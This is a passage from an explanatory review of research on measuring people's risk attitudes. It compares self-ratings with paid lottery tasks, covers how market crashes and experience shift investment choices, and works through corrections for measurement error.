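Someone with an r of 2.25 should hold 69% of her wealth in stocks. With any of the other three values, she should borrow heavily to hold stocks worth 2.7 to 5 times her wealth, which no adviser would recommend. The groups came from the same panel, so the difference between these portfolios comes mainly from the choice of task.

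An individual's r is also a weak predictor of her other lottery choices. In the two online experiments, the economist used the r from each task to predict the same people's choices in 32 further pairs of lotteries. Assuming that everyone was risk-neutral predicted 65% of the choices correctly. Using each person's r from the Holt–Laury list or the investment game raised this by 2 to 5 percentage points, to between 67% and 70%. Using r from the choice among six lotteries, which the economist included only in the second experiment, predicted 61% correctly, which was worse than assuming risk neutrality.

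### From the lab to the household

To find out what the five measures predict, Charness and colleagues also had all 1,122 panel members make three financial decisions in the experiment. Participants divided €100 among three projects, the riskier ones offering higher returns, and decided how much insurance to buy against a 10% chance of losing €10. They also chose between a fixed interest rate of 7% on a small loan and rates that started lower but could change every year. The table shows which measures were related to these decisions at the 5% significance level, after the researchers controlled for age, sex and income.

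| Measure | Portfolio | Mortgage | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General self-rating | yes | yes | no |
| Financial self-rating | yes | yes | no |
| Investment game | yes | yes | no |
| Choice among six lotteries | yes | yes | no |
| Holt–Laury list | yes | no | yes |
| Pair of complex lists | no | no | no |

Simple measures predicted better than complex ones, which is evidence against the idea that a more refined theory yields a more useful measure. Charness and colleagues note that the simple tasks also look more like the financial decisions, which may have helped them. The two self-ratings predicted the portfolio and mortgage choices as reliably as the best of the paid tasks did. If paid choices revealed risk attitudes better than self-ratings do, the ratings should have done worse here, where the decisions being predicted resembled the tasks.

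The researchers then examined six kinds of behaviour outside the lab: savings, the share of money in risky investments, ownership of investment property, financial insurance, a voluntary deductible on health insurance, and self-employment. They tested every measure against every behaviour, and none of the 36 combinations was significant, even at the lenient 10% level. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results on average.

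The tasks probably failed because the sample was too small. The self-ratings failed as well, even though they had predicted both stock ownership and self-employment in the much larger German survey. Each measure went to only 200 to 250 people, and many of them did not answer the questions about savings and investments. In a group of 250, random error is about as large as the 2.9-point difference in stock ownership found in the German survey, so a study of this size would usually miss it.

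Charness and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by pooling the r values from all the paid tasks. The pooled measure was weakly related to holding insurance, as expected. It was also weakly related to owning investment property, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, as was its tiny link with risky investments. By their estimate, only the test on self-employment had the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect. We can safely conclude that any link between these tasks and household finances is small, but we can't tell from the study whether ratings or tasks better predict what people do with their own money.

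### A bet in 2016 and a year of investments

Most studies of this kind measure risk attitude only after people have made their investments. In *Can the risky investment game predict real world investments?*, Holden and Tilahun (2022) measured it beforehand with a game. In 2016, they gave members of rural business groups in northern Ethiopia 30 birr each, about a day's wage. Players could keep the money or bet any part of it on an even chance of getting back three times the amount they bet. On average they bet 44% of the money, and one in ten bet all of it.

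A year later, 966 of the players reported what they had since spent on livestock, durable goods, other productive assets and business activities. The total averaged 9,429 birr, more than 300 times the stake in the game. The share players had bet did not significantly predict any of the four kinds of investment or the total.

However, the estimates are imprecise. In the simplest model, people who bet everything later invested about a third more in total than people who bet nothing, but the 95% interval runs from roughly a quarter less to more than twice as much, so there could still be a moderate effect. It is also unclear whether bolder people should be expected to buy more livestock, since a family may keep a few animals as savings against a bad year.

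Holden and Tilahun also had players repeat the game with hypothetical money. The players' real and hypothetical bets correlated at only 0.135, and at 0.20 among people who remembered their first bet and its outcome perfectly. The switch to hypothetical money may explain part of this inconsistency, though the Innsbruck results suggest only a small part. Bets this inconsistent are unlikely to predict anything else.

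### What defenders of the tasks reply

Some defenders say that the stakes were too small, since a day's wage or a few euros gives people little reason to think hard. Experiments with scaled-up prizes show that people become more cautious as real prizes grow. This reply supports the principle of revealed preference but counts against most of the tasks that researchers use. If the risk-aversion coefficient r rises with the stakes, a €9 experiment gives the wrong r for €90,000 of savings, whether or not the experimenter pays the €9. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* takes Holt and Laury's results to mean that neither hypothetical choices nor choices with low payoffs predict high-stakes decisions well.

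Behaviour outside the lab has many causes besides risk preference. People judge risks differently, copy successful neighbours and make decisions with a spouse. Charness and colleagues cite an estimate that 56% of American households ask financial professionals for advice. Their portfolios may reflect the adviser's attitude as much as their own. A task could therefore measure risk tolerance perfectly and still be only weakly related to such decisions.

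That is true, but it applies equally to self-reports, which predict more. SAFE mentions, as a side result of the incentive project, that clients' answers to the simple questions most banks use match their stock ownership and the share of stocks in their portfolios quite well. The clients reported those holdings themselves, so the result was not checked against account records. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) reports the same ranking outside finance. When people chose between bolder and more cautious advice on dilemmas from their own lives, their survey answers predicted which they preferred, but their paid lottery choices did not.

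The most promising reply is that a task should look more like investing. The Dutch results support this, since the tasks predicted only decisions that resembled them. Charness and colleagues suggest that people carry a way of choosing from one task to another only when the two seem alike to them. But a simulated market that hides the odds, as real markets do, makes choices depend on people's forecasts again, so the task loses the advantage it had over questionnaires even without payment.

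### A simulated portfolio and a pension

A lab measure of risk attitude can be valid for a simulated portfolio and still be a poor predictor of how someone invests a pension. In a simulation, everyone faces the same returns over the same few rounds, so differences in attitude explain much of the difference in their choices. Pensions also differ because of employers' default plans, tax rules, age, a partner's income and neglect.

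Suppose risk tolerance correlates at 0.7 with choices in the simulation and at 0.3 with the share of stocks in people's pensions. Suppose also that a lab task correlates at 0.5 with risk tolerance and is related to both outcomes only through it. The task will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the simulated choices and at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with the pension share. It accounts for about 12% of the variation in the first and 2% in the second, although it measures risk tolerance equally well in both cases.

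This calculation assumes that people have the same attitude to risk in both settings, which is doubtful. Among the Ethiopian players, neither income, livestock nor other assets predicted how much they bet. Holden and Tilahun take this as a sign of narrow bracketing, which means considering a bet separately from the rest of one's money. People can easily treat a simulated portfolio this way because its losses don't affect their rent or groceries, but someone who will have to live on her pension can't treat it as separate.

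## The case that risk-taking depends on the market and on experience

On the situational view, if an investor says she would hold her stocks through a 20% fall and then sells them, both her answer and her sale can reflect her real attitude to risk at the time. She answered when she had no recent losses and expected markets to carry on much as before, but sold after watching her savings shrink for weeks and coming to expect worse. A single risk-tolerance score leaves out her recent experience and expectations.

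A crash could make an investor sell stocks by changing her forecasts or by raising her r. Advisers can use a formula to turn r into a portfolio. With the earlier figures, including a standard deviation of 18%, an investor with an r of 2 should hold 77% of her wealth in stocks. If a crash convinces her that the standard deviation is really 25%, the formula gives 40%, although her r hasn't changed. It also gives 40% if she keeps her old forecasts and her r rises to 3.9. Someone who sees only the sale can't tell which of these happened.

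A change in r would count against the view that risk attitude is a stable trait, but a change in people's forecasts would not. The experiments and surveys therefore have to show both that people take less risk after a crash and whether their forecasts changed.

### Living through a crash or seeing it in a graph

Research on household surveys from 1960 to 2007 found that Americans who had lived through large economic shocks such as the Great Depression were less likely to own stocks. But generations differ in many ways besides the crashes they remember. *Description and experience* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2016) avoided this problem by assigning crashes at random in a simulated market. Hertwig, the psychologist who called risk preference a personality characteristic, defends the trait view but helped produce some of the best-known evidence that choices depend on experience.

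Each of 200 participants had an imaginary portfolio of €100. Every simulated month, they divided it between cash, which earned 0.25%, and a fund that followed the Spanish stock index from 1999 to 2013. The index fell by 57% at the start of that period and by 52% from late 2007. The researchers changed the dates so that participants would not recognise the market.

One group invested from the first month and lived through the first crash. Another began in month 40, after that crash had ended. Two more groups began in month 100 after studying a graph of earlier prices, which included the first crash for one group and left it out for the other. The researchers compared the choices of all four groups from month 100 onwards, when everyone faced the same market and the second crash was about to begin.

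A second experiment, with 161 new participants, turned the price chart upside down, so the crashes became booms and the long rise between them became a long decline. A third experiment used the original market again but gave newcomers as much money as earlier participants had at that point. The table shows the average share of the portfolio in stocks from month 100.

| Group | Original market | Reversed market | Original market, equal wealth |
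|---|---|---|---|
| Invested through the first crash or boom | 22.4% | 24.8% | 22.4% (same people) |
| Began investing after it | 26.9% | 16.2% | 27.5% |
| Saw it in a graph | 37.1% | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| Saw a graph without it | 38.1% | 27.3% | 30.0% |

People who had lived through the crash held far less in stocks than people who had seen it in a graph. Those shown a graph invested about the same whether or not it included the crash. Telling a client about 2008 may therefore do little to prepare her for a similar crash.

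The effect of the crash itself is less certain. Those who lived through it invested 4.5 percentage points less than those who started investing afterwards, but the 95% interval runs from 11 points less to 1.7 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. The equal-wealth experiment gave almost the same result, but it reused the same 50 people who had lived through the crash, so it isn't independent confirmation. The boom had a clearer effect. People who had invested through it later held 8.7 points more in stocks than those who had missed it, with an interval from 4 to 13 points.

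Yet in both markets, people who had been investing took less risk than people who had only seen a graph. Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that this is due to myopic loss aversion, the combination of loss aversion and checking investments too often. Someone who invests month by month suffers every small drop, while someone looking at a graph of eight years sees all the drops at once and loses no money.

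Differences in wealth may also explain part of the gap between people who had invested and people who had seen a graph. When newcomers started with the same wealth as the earlier investors, the gap shrank from 13 points to 5.3. The researchers conclude that wealth does not drive the gap, which is true of the part that remained, but more than half had disappeared. The earlier investors had also made at least 60 decisions by month 100, and some may have been tired of the task. Their choices had little effect on their pay, since everyone in the first experiment earned between €7.10 and €8.95.

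To separate beliefs from risk aversion, the researchers fitted a version of the portfolio formula to each person's choices in the original market. By this estimate, people who had been investing were more risk-averse than people who had seen a graph. The smaller effect of the crash came from beliefs, because those who had lived through it acted as if they expected larger price swings. But the researchers inferred these expectations from the same choices they were trying to explain, rather than asking participants, so the separation is reliable only if the formula is. The estimates for the reversed market were too unreliable to interpret.

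Nearly all participants also reacted to the latest price change, regardless of their earlier experience. In the original market, 91% tended to put more into stocks after a rise and less after a fall. Measuring a person's risk tolerance by one month's choice would therefore have given a different result a month later.

### Sampling returns without losing money

Experience can also make people bolder. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015), students in Zurich chose one of five investments based on the American stock market. The safest paid a guaranteed 3.6%. Three protected between 80% and 100% of the money but gave up part of the gains, and the riskiest followed the market without protection. The researchers told participants the market's average annual return (8.2%), its standard deviation (18%) and the ranges into which returns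 usually fell.

After choosing an investment, each student used a computer to draw 130 random yearly returns, 30 for the market and 20 for each investment, and then chose again. One of the two choices, picked at random, determined the student's payment on a stake worth about $25. Of the 105 students in the main experiment, 35% switched to a riskier investment and 16% to a safer one.

Participants made the second choice right after the sampling, in a session of about an hour. Nobody tested them again weeks later, so the experiment gives no evidence that the change lasted. They didn't regret it immediately, though, since they were about as satisfied after seeing the result of the second choice as after the first.

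The students became bolder partly because they had been too pessimistic. The market lost money in 23% of years, but the typical student put the chance of a loss at 35% before sampling and 25% afterwards. Students also underestimated the chance of a gain above 10%, and sampling corrected only part of this error. The shift looks like a change in beliefs rather than in risk tolerance, and Bradbury and colleagues present it that way. They want investors to understand the risks better so that their choices fit their existing preferences.

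Students' ratings of their own attitude to financial risk helped to predict which investment they chose before the sampling, but not afterwards. A self-rating may partly reflect what a person imagines investing to be like, and so become less useful once she has a better idea of it.

However, much of the switching was unrelated to learning. In a control experiment, 48 students sampled first and read the description only before their second choice. About 44% still switched, 19% to something riskier and 25% to something safer, a difference that could be due to chance. People's choices are inconsistent even over an hour, and sampling affects only the direction in which they switch.

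### When experience makes people bolder or more cautious

The Zurich students saw yearly returns, while participants in the Spanish market saw monthly ones, which changes how often an investor sees a loss. If the American market has the average and standard deviation that the students were told, and monthly returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the average monthly return is about 0.7% and the standard deviation about 5.2%. The market then falls in roughly 45% of months, whereas the students saw it fall in about 23% of years. The same investment therefore looks about twice as likely to lose money when an investor checks it monthly instead of yearly.

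The students also learned about the market from bad draws without losing anything, whereas a bad month in the Spanish simulation reduced the participant's portfolio and, slightly, her pay. The students had started out too worried about losses, so an accurate sample reassured them. The Spanish participants, by contrast, saw a single history with two crashes.

Experience should therefore encourage people when it shows them that losses are rarer than they feared, and discourage them when they keep losing their own money. Both experiments fit this explanation, but they differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which matters most. If the explanation is right, a simulator can push a client toward or away from risk, depending on how its designer sets it up. For example, an adviser who wants to sell stocks could show clients yearly returns and present this as education.

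The description of a task can also affect how much risk people take. Earlier research found that people took more risk after gains when experimenters called the choice a lottery, but more risk after losses when they called it an investment. If that finding holds, an adviser who uses a lottery task may misjudge how a client will react to a falling portfolio, even if the client takes the task seriously.

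### Practice as an alternative explanation

Practice with a task might change people's choices without changing their attitude to risk. An experiment in California gave this some support. Its 99 participants chose among six lotteries, practised with real dice for 24 unpaid rounds and chose again, and more of them moved towards risk than away from it. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested whether this shift depended on how simple the task was. In their experiment, 97 economics students in Bari went through the same 24 rounds. Each student did one of two easy tasks, a single choice among five or six lotteries, and one of two harder tasks, a list of 10 or 20 choices between pairs of lotteries.

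There was no market to forecast, and everyone knew the odds. Even so, people changed their choices in half of the 169 usable cases. They took more risk in 48 cases and less in 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The average choice barely changed in three of the four tasks and became slightly riskier in the fourth, a choice among five lotteries.

Caferra and colleagues report significant shifts in both directions for most of the tasks. But they tested whether the share of people who moved in a given direction differed from 50%, and the significant results mean only that fewer than half did. The mistakes students made when writing down their practice results are better evidence that the method matters. In the two lists, students who made more mistakes later chose the safe option more often, even after adjusting for their first choices. They made roughly one extra safe choice for every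 15 mistakes. There was no such link in the simpler tasks, so some of the apparent caution is probably confusion.

The experiment had no group that chose twice without practice, so it can't separate the effect of practice from ordinary inconsistency. But it gives an idea of how much people's choices change without a market. About as many of the Zurich students changed their choices, but they moved towards risk about twice as often as away from it. Practice also can't easily explain the Spanish results. The group that invested from the first month had the most practice in both markets, and it took less risk than the late starters after the crash but more after the boom.

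### What investors expected in 2008 and 2009

A real crash puts people's own savings at stake, but it also changes their forecasts, jobs and wealth at the same time. In *Who takes Risks When and Why*, Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013) tried to separate some of these influences by surveying customers of Barclays' online brokerage every three months from September 2008 to June 2009. Nearly all responses to the first survey came before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The 617 people who took part at least once were mostly men, and their typical income was twice the British median.

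In each survey, respondents divided an imaginary £100,000 between the British stock market and an investment with a guaranteed return of 4%. They also rated their own attitude to risk and gave their expectations for the market over the next three months, both as ratings and as percentages. Because everyone got the same imaginary sum each time, losses in their actual portfolios didn't reduce the amount they could invest in the exercise. The table gives the average answers.

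| Measure | Sept 2008 | Dec 2008 | March 2009 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share put into stocks | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Willingness to put a large sum into a high-risk investment (1–7) | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Rating of market risk (1–7) | 4.76 | 5.17 | 5.15 | 4.52 |
| Rating of expected return (1–7) | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.20 |
| Forecast return over three months | 1.6% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

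Stated risk attitudes barely changed, as expected from the stability of self-reports over years. Among people who answered all four surveys, most never changed their answer by more than one point. Ratings of market risk rose after Lehman's collapse and fell again by June, at roughly the same times as the amounts invested changed. Expected returns rose even while people were investing less, because many investors thought prices would recover.

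Weber and colleagues then looked at changes in people's investments between surveys. In all three intervals, people who increased their stock investments had become more positive about returns than people who reduced them. From September to December, those who cut back had also come to see the market as riskier. Changes in the percentage forecasts predicted almost nothing about these shifts, and changes in stated attitude predicted very little.

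The gap between ratings and percentages is hard to explain if investors calculate. The researchers think a rating captures hopes and fears that people leave out when asked for a figure. A client might forecast the same return as last year but want to sell because she feels the market has become dangerous. An adviser who asked only for her forecast would miss that reason.

These results favour changed beliefs over changed tolerance, but they leave part of the fall unexplained. When the researchers added all the market expectations to an analysis that already included stated attitudes, the estimated drop in investment between September and March did not shrink. Expectations help to explain which investors cut back, but not why investors as a group did. Risk tolerance may have fallen in a way the attitude question missed. British interest rates also dropped sharply that winter, which made a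 guaranteed 4% a much better offer.

A survey of clients of the investment company Vanguard found a similar change in beliefs in 2020. Researchers questioned them in February, near the market's peak, in March, after a fall of more than 20%, and in April, after a partial recovery. The average investor became more pessimistic about the near future. The perceived chance of a large market drop rose from 4.5% in February to 8% in April, according to Institutional Investor's *What Investors Said And Actually Did During the Covid-19 Crash*, which interviewed the economist Stefano Giglio about the study.

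Even a shift of 3.5 percentage points could justify a large sale. Suppose a large drop means losing 30% and that the market would otherwise gain 8%. The extra chance of a crash then lowers the expected return by 3.5% of the 38-point gap between those outcomes, or about 1.3 points. For the investor with an r of 2, the portfolio formula cuts the share of stocks from 77% to about 57%, even without counting the increase in variance, so she could sell about a quarter of her stocks with no change in her risk tolerance.

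### Professionals before and during the 2020 crash

If falling markets also change risk tolerance, people should invest less even in an asset whose prospects haven't changed. Huber, Huber and Kirchler (2020) tested this in *Market Shocks and Professionals' Investment Behavior* by running the same experiment before and during the pandemic. In December 2019, they asked 202 finance professionals, mostly portfolio managers, advisers and traders in Europe, to invest in artificial stocks whose returns came from old market data. They repeated the experiment with 113 other professionals between 16 and 31 March 2020, after European stocks had fallen by more than a third in a month.

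The professionals put 77% of their money into the stock in December and 68% in March, a relative drop of about 12%. On average, they forecast the same return in both months. They rated the stock as less risky in March, at 4.55 instead of 4.89 on a seven-point scale, presumably because it seemed calm compared with the real market. Expecting the same return at less risk should have led them to invest more, so Huber and colleagues conclude that they had become more risk-averse.

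The professionals' answers to the 0-to-10 questions about general and financial risk had not changed significantly. Those who rated themselves as more willing to take financial risks did invest more, in line with the trait view, but an adviser who repeated the question in March would not have learned that the group as a whole had become more cautious.

This is the strongest evidence that a real crash changes risk tolerance as well as beliefs, but different people took part each time. The researchers feared that repeat participants would remember the artificial crash. The two groups were similar in age, sex and education, and adjusting for these and other characteristics reduced the drop only from 8.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Still, fund managers who had time for a 20-minute experiment in the worst weeks of a crash may differ from those who had time in December.

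The forecasts also do not rule out a substantial fall in expectations. The professionals expected an average return of about 1.6% a month both times, but their answers varied so much that the true difference could be as large as 2.2 percentage points in either direction.

The researchers ran the same comparison with 498 students, who invested 57% in December and 56% in March. Only about a third of the students had bought any financial product in the previous five years, and most read financial news once a week or less, so they may not have felt the crash in the same way. Other studies of the pandemic had mixed results. Students in Wuhan who were more exposed to it invested less in a hypothetical choice, another group of students took more risk early in the pandemic, and a study of professional traders and students found no change between 2019 and April 2020.

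### Thinking about a crash

Countercyclical risk aversion is the idea that investors become more risk-averse in bad times. It appeals to economists because it would help explain why stock prices swing so widely: if falling prices frighten investors into selling, prices fall further. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, set up a mobile lab at a trade fair for finance professionals to test the idea without waiting for a crash.

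Half of the participants saw a chart of a booming stock market and answered questions about how they would invest in it. The other half did the same with a crashing market. Psychologists call this priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before an unrelated decision. Everyone then played the investment game with 200 Swiss francs and known odds. The boom group invested 58% of the money, and the crash group invested 45%.

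Participants were told the odds, so the chart could not have changed their beliefs about the gamble, and nobody had lost any money. In a version with unknown odds, the crash group also invested less than the boom group, although both groups guessed the same odds. The crash group reported more fear, and more fearful people invested less. In another experiment, participants took less risk when they expected painful electric shocks at random moments than when they expected mild ones. So fear of something unrelated to the investment can make people more cautious.

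Two later studies did not reproduce the results with people outside finance. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the test with students and found no effect on investment and no consistent emotional reaction. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four experiments with 1,939 people on Amazon's online job marketplace. In the first, they reused the original charts and most of the questions and found no effect on emotions or investment. For the other three, they wrote new material to provoke stronger feelings. Some of it changed people's mood, but it had no significant effect on how much they invested.

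Small samples can't explain the failure to replicate, because Alempaki and colleagues had over six times the 296 participants they calculate are needed for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The original result may have been a fluke, or a real effect that the first experiment greatly overestimated. Low stakes could also have contributed, because online participants had the equivalent of $2 to invest, though the researchers point out that other priming experiments have found effects with smaller stakes. The explanation most favourable to Cohn and colleagues is that a chart of a crash frightens only people whose work depends on the market. Alempaki and colleagues found no support for fear as the cause. Where the material had changed people's mood, those who felt better in general took more risk.

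The students who did not react to the 2020 crash fit the idea that only professionals react, but a survey of Italian bank customers does not. In 2009, after the financial crisis, these customers would have accepted a smaller sure sum in place of the same hypothetical lottery than in 2007. They were ordinary clients, and their market forecasts should have had little effect on how they valued a lottery, although their wealth and much else had changed since 2007. So there is good evidence that a falling market changes what an adviser's typical client expects, but much weaker evidence that it changes how much risk she would accept if her expectations stayed the same.

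## Is the weak correlation caused by measurement error?

The investor who rates herself 8 and then bets 27 cents may do both within an hour, with no market crash in between to change her attitude to risk. Random error might explain the gap, since her rating depends partly on which memories come to mind and her bet partly on whether she reads the odds properly. If both are noisy measures of one trait, an adviser could close the gap by measuring more often. The adviser has to choose between them if they measure different things.

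### How noise weakens a correlation

Write each observed score as a true value plus a random error:

rating = T + e, and lottery choice = U + d.

T and U are the average scores a person would get over endless repetitions. We assume that the errors e and d are unrelated to each other and to T and U. A correlation is the covariance of two scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors don't change the covariance, because people who happen to rate themselves too high are no more likely to choose too boldly. But the errors spread the scores out, which increases their standard deviations.

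Reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed scores. The standard deviation of the ratings therefore equals that of T divided by the square root of the ratings' reliability, and the same holds for the choices. Putting this into the definition of a correlation gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of choices).

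Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.5 for the lottery choices and 0.8 for the ratings. The observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation and correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root.

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated average reliabilities of 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for tasks. With that much measurement error, the two kinds of measure would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, if they captured exactly the same trait. The actual correlation was only about 0.1, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 without measurement error. Measurement error therefore seems to explain only part of the weak correlation, though this is a rough estimate because these are averages over very different measures.

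### Measuring everything twice

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed a more precise correction in *Experimenting with Measurement Error* and applied it to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. Their method requires two measurements of the same thing, such as two similar lottery lists, and uses one as an instrumental variable to help isolate the error-free part of the other.

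With the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 from the example, and all scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correction works as follows:

1. Predict people's ratings from their choices in the first list. The slope is 0.32, which is too flat because half the variation in the list is error.
2. Use the second list as the instrument. Its errors are unrelated to those in the first, so whatever the two lists share must come from the true value. Dividing the covariance of the second list with the ratings (0.32) by its covariance with the first list (0.5) gives a slope of 0.63.
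3. Swap the two lists, repeat the calculation and combine the results. Each participant now appears in the data twice, so the researchers adjust the margin of error to avoid treating one person as two.
4. Turn the slope into a correlation by allowing for the noise in the ratings as well, which requires a second rating. Here that means multiplying 0.63 by √(0.5/0.8), which gives the true 0.50.

The method requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent. But someone who misunderstands one lottery list will probably misunderstand the next, and someone who likes to switch in the middle row will do so in both. The method treats such repeated errors as part of the person's true score, so it corrects too little. It can also correct too much, because it counts real changes in a person's attitude between the two measurements as noise.

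A high corrected correlation would therefore be good evidence for a single trait, but a low one could mean either that the measures capture different attitudes or that people make the same mistake every time they complete one of them.

### Testing 4,282 Dutch workers

*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correction raised the correlations among three paid tasks and the general self-rating in the Californian data from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71. The paper also applies the correction to a much broader sample, which matters because Snowberg and Yariv found more measurement error among people who were not students.

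The 4,282 participants, employees and self-employed people, completed two online sessions in May and June 2020. In both, they rated their willingness to take risks in general, with money, at work and with their health. They also did four kinds of paid task. Three were lists of lottery choices, including one of the Holt–Laury type and one that compared a lottery with increasing guaranteed amounts. In the fourth, a time-budget task, they divided €75 between a payment in eight weeks and a later one that might not arrive. One participant in five received money, €77 on average, for a randomly chosen decision.

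| Measures compared | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery list with lottery list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Time-budget task with lottery list | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Self-rating with self-rating | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Task with self-rating | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Noise explains much of the disagreement between similar measures. After correction for noise, the general and financial ratings are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation between the lottery lists also rises substantially, to 0.88, but this figure is less certain than the others because participants completed one of the lists only once. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds a similar pattern for two other related methods, choosing between lotteries and stating what a lottery is worth. The two were highly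 correlated, and a sizable share of the apparent conflicts between them were small enough to be noise.

But even the highest corrected correlation between tasks and self-ratings is only 0.39, which means that they share about 15% of their variation. If both measured the same trait, the corrected correlation should be close to 1.

The gap also doesn't seem to arise because people think of careers or health when they answer the general question. If it did, the financial rating should agree better than the general rating with choices about money, but it agreed slightly less well with every task.

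One weakness of the design is that participants did both versions of a task in the same session but gave their two ratings in different sessions. Anyone who was tired or confused that day would have made similar mistakes in both versions, and the correction would not have removed them. The size of the corrections implies a reliability of about 0.5 for the two lottery lists that participants completed twice. That is double the average for tasks in the meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, and some of the difference may come from participants repeating their mistakes.

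### Which measures matched the official records

Statistics Netherlands linked the answers to official records of savings, investments, debts and self-employment. This avoids the small sample and self-reported finances that weakened the study by Charness and colleagues. Bokern and colleagues also asked how closely people followed the advice on distancing and handwashing during the first Covid-19 lockdown.

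There were seven outcomes in all, because the researchers counted both whether a household had investments and how large a share of its financial assets they made up. Each of the four self-ratings was significantly related to at least six of the seven outcomes. No task was related to more than three, and two tasks were related only to distancing.

After correction for measurement error, people who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments, which 30% of people had on average. The corresponding difference for the lottery lists was 1 or 2 points and could have been due to chance. The records don't distinguish stocks from bonds, so some of these investors may have taken little risk. People who rated their willingness to take career risks one standard deviation higher were 12 points more likely to be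 self-employed, compared with 2 points for the time-budget task.

The correction made the significant links larger but made no others significant, partly because it increases the margin of error along with the estimate. But the sample was large enough to rule out a strong effect. For the Holt–Laury type of list, the 95% interval for having investments runs from about 2 points less to 6 points more, well below the 11 points for the financial rating.

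Confusion may still hide part of what the tasks measure. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who had made no detectable mistakes and had called the instructions completely clear. In this group, a one-standard-deviation difference on the Holt–Laury type of list was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher probability of having investments, close to the 13 points for the financial rating. The researchers conclude that their results are largely unchanged because the tasks still predicted savings, debt and most other behaviour poorly, which is fair for the tasks as a whole. But for the decision an adviser cares about most, whether to invest, a lottery list may work nearly as well as a question if the client fully understands it. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 18 points, and three-quarters of the participants failed at least one of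 the two criteria.

### Why paid tasks disagree with one another

If paid choices reveal a single preference, different tasks should give similar values of the risk-aversion parameter r. Holzmeister and Stefan tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* with 198 students in Innsbruck. Each student did four tasks in random order: the bomb task, the Holt–Laury list, a choice among six lotteries, and a list comparing one lottery with various sure amounts.

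A choice in one of these tasks is compatible with a range of values for r. The researchers called two choices consistent if their ranges overlapped. Four tasks make six pairs, and the average student was consistent in 2.8 of them, or 47%. Some overlap occurs by chance, so they compared this result with simulated players. Those who chose completely at random were consistent in 1.3 pairs.

Another simulation drew each choice independently from the choices that real students had made in that task, so an imaginary student might combine one person's bomb-task choice with another's lottery choice. These imaginary students were about as consistent as the real ones. Simulated players with a stable r and some random noise did not reproduce the pattern.

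The students' choices correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across tasks, which could not happen if they had chosen independently, so the tasks may still have something in common. The overlap between ranges is a crude measure, and a correlation of that size hardly changes it. The amount of noise in the simulation was also assumed, and more noise might have fitted better.

Holzmeister and Stefan also asked students after each task how risky their choice had been, from 1 to 7. On average, students rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk. The estimated r was 0.39 for the choice among six lotteries and 0.84 for the list with sure amounts, and students recognised the difference. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore doubt that such behaviour should be called inconsistent. The ratings count against the idea that people try to take the same risk every time and fail by accident.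 However, a student who always picks something near the middle of the menu may notice that the middle option is riskier in one task than in another without having wanted more risk.

The disagreement extends beyond students in Innsbruck. Crosetto (2022), in *What are we measuring when we measure risk attitudes*, pooled data on 17,321 people from his own and other researchers' experiments. No two tasks correlated above 0.35, and agreement got worse when he converted the choices into values of r. The tasks also correlated only weakly with questionnaires. The pool includes the Innsbruck students and the participants of Frey and colleagues, so its results are not fully independent of those studies.

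Bokern and colleagues cite a British study that makes it unlikely that measurement error explains all of the weak correlation. Its 661 participants answered two lottery lists with different stakes fairly consistently, with a correlation of 0.67 between the results. Yet the correlations between different kinds of task were only 0.12 to 0.19.

Tasks can also produce different results because of how they are designed. A cautious player who makes a random mistake has more room to err towards risk than towards safety, and each task's menu of options limits mistakes differently. Crosetto (2025), in *Eliciting risk attitudes*, describes simulations in which 100,000 virtual players with known preferences did four tasks, in some versions with random errors. The design of the tasks explained some of the differences between them, especially for the bomb task and the choice among lotteries, but it did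 not explain the results of the investment game. Crosetto concludes that correcting for this bias, like correcting for measurement error, "helps marginally".

### Prudence and temperance

A self-rating might predict behaviour better than a lottery choice because it covers more than risk aversion. Crosetto cites an experiment in which about 7,000 people, about 2,500 of them finance professionals, rated the riskiness of assets from descriptions of their returns. Their ratings depended mainly on the probability of a loss rather than on the variance, the usual measure of spread in economics. Two gambles can have the same average and variance but differ in how often, or how badly, a player loses. Economists use the terms prudence and temperance to describe people's attitudes to such differences.

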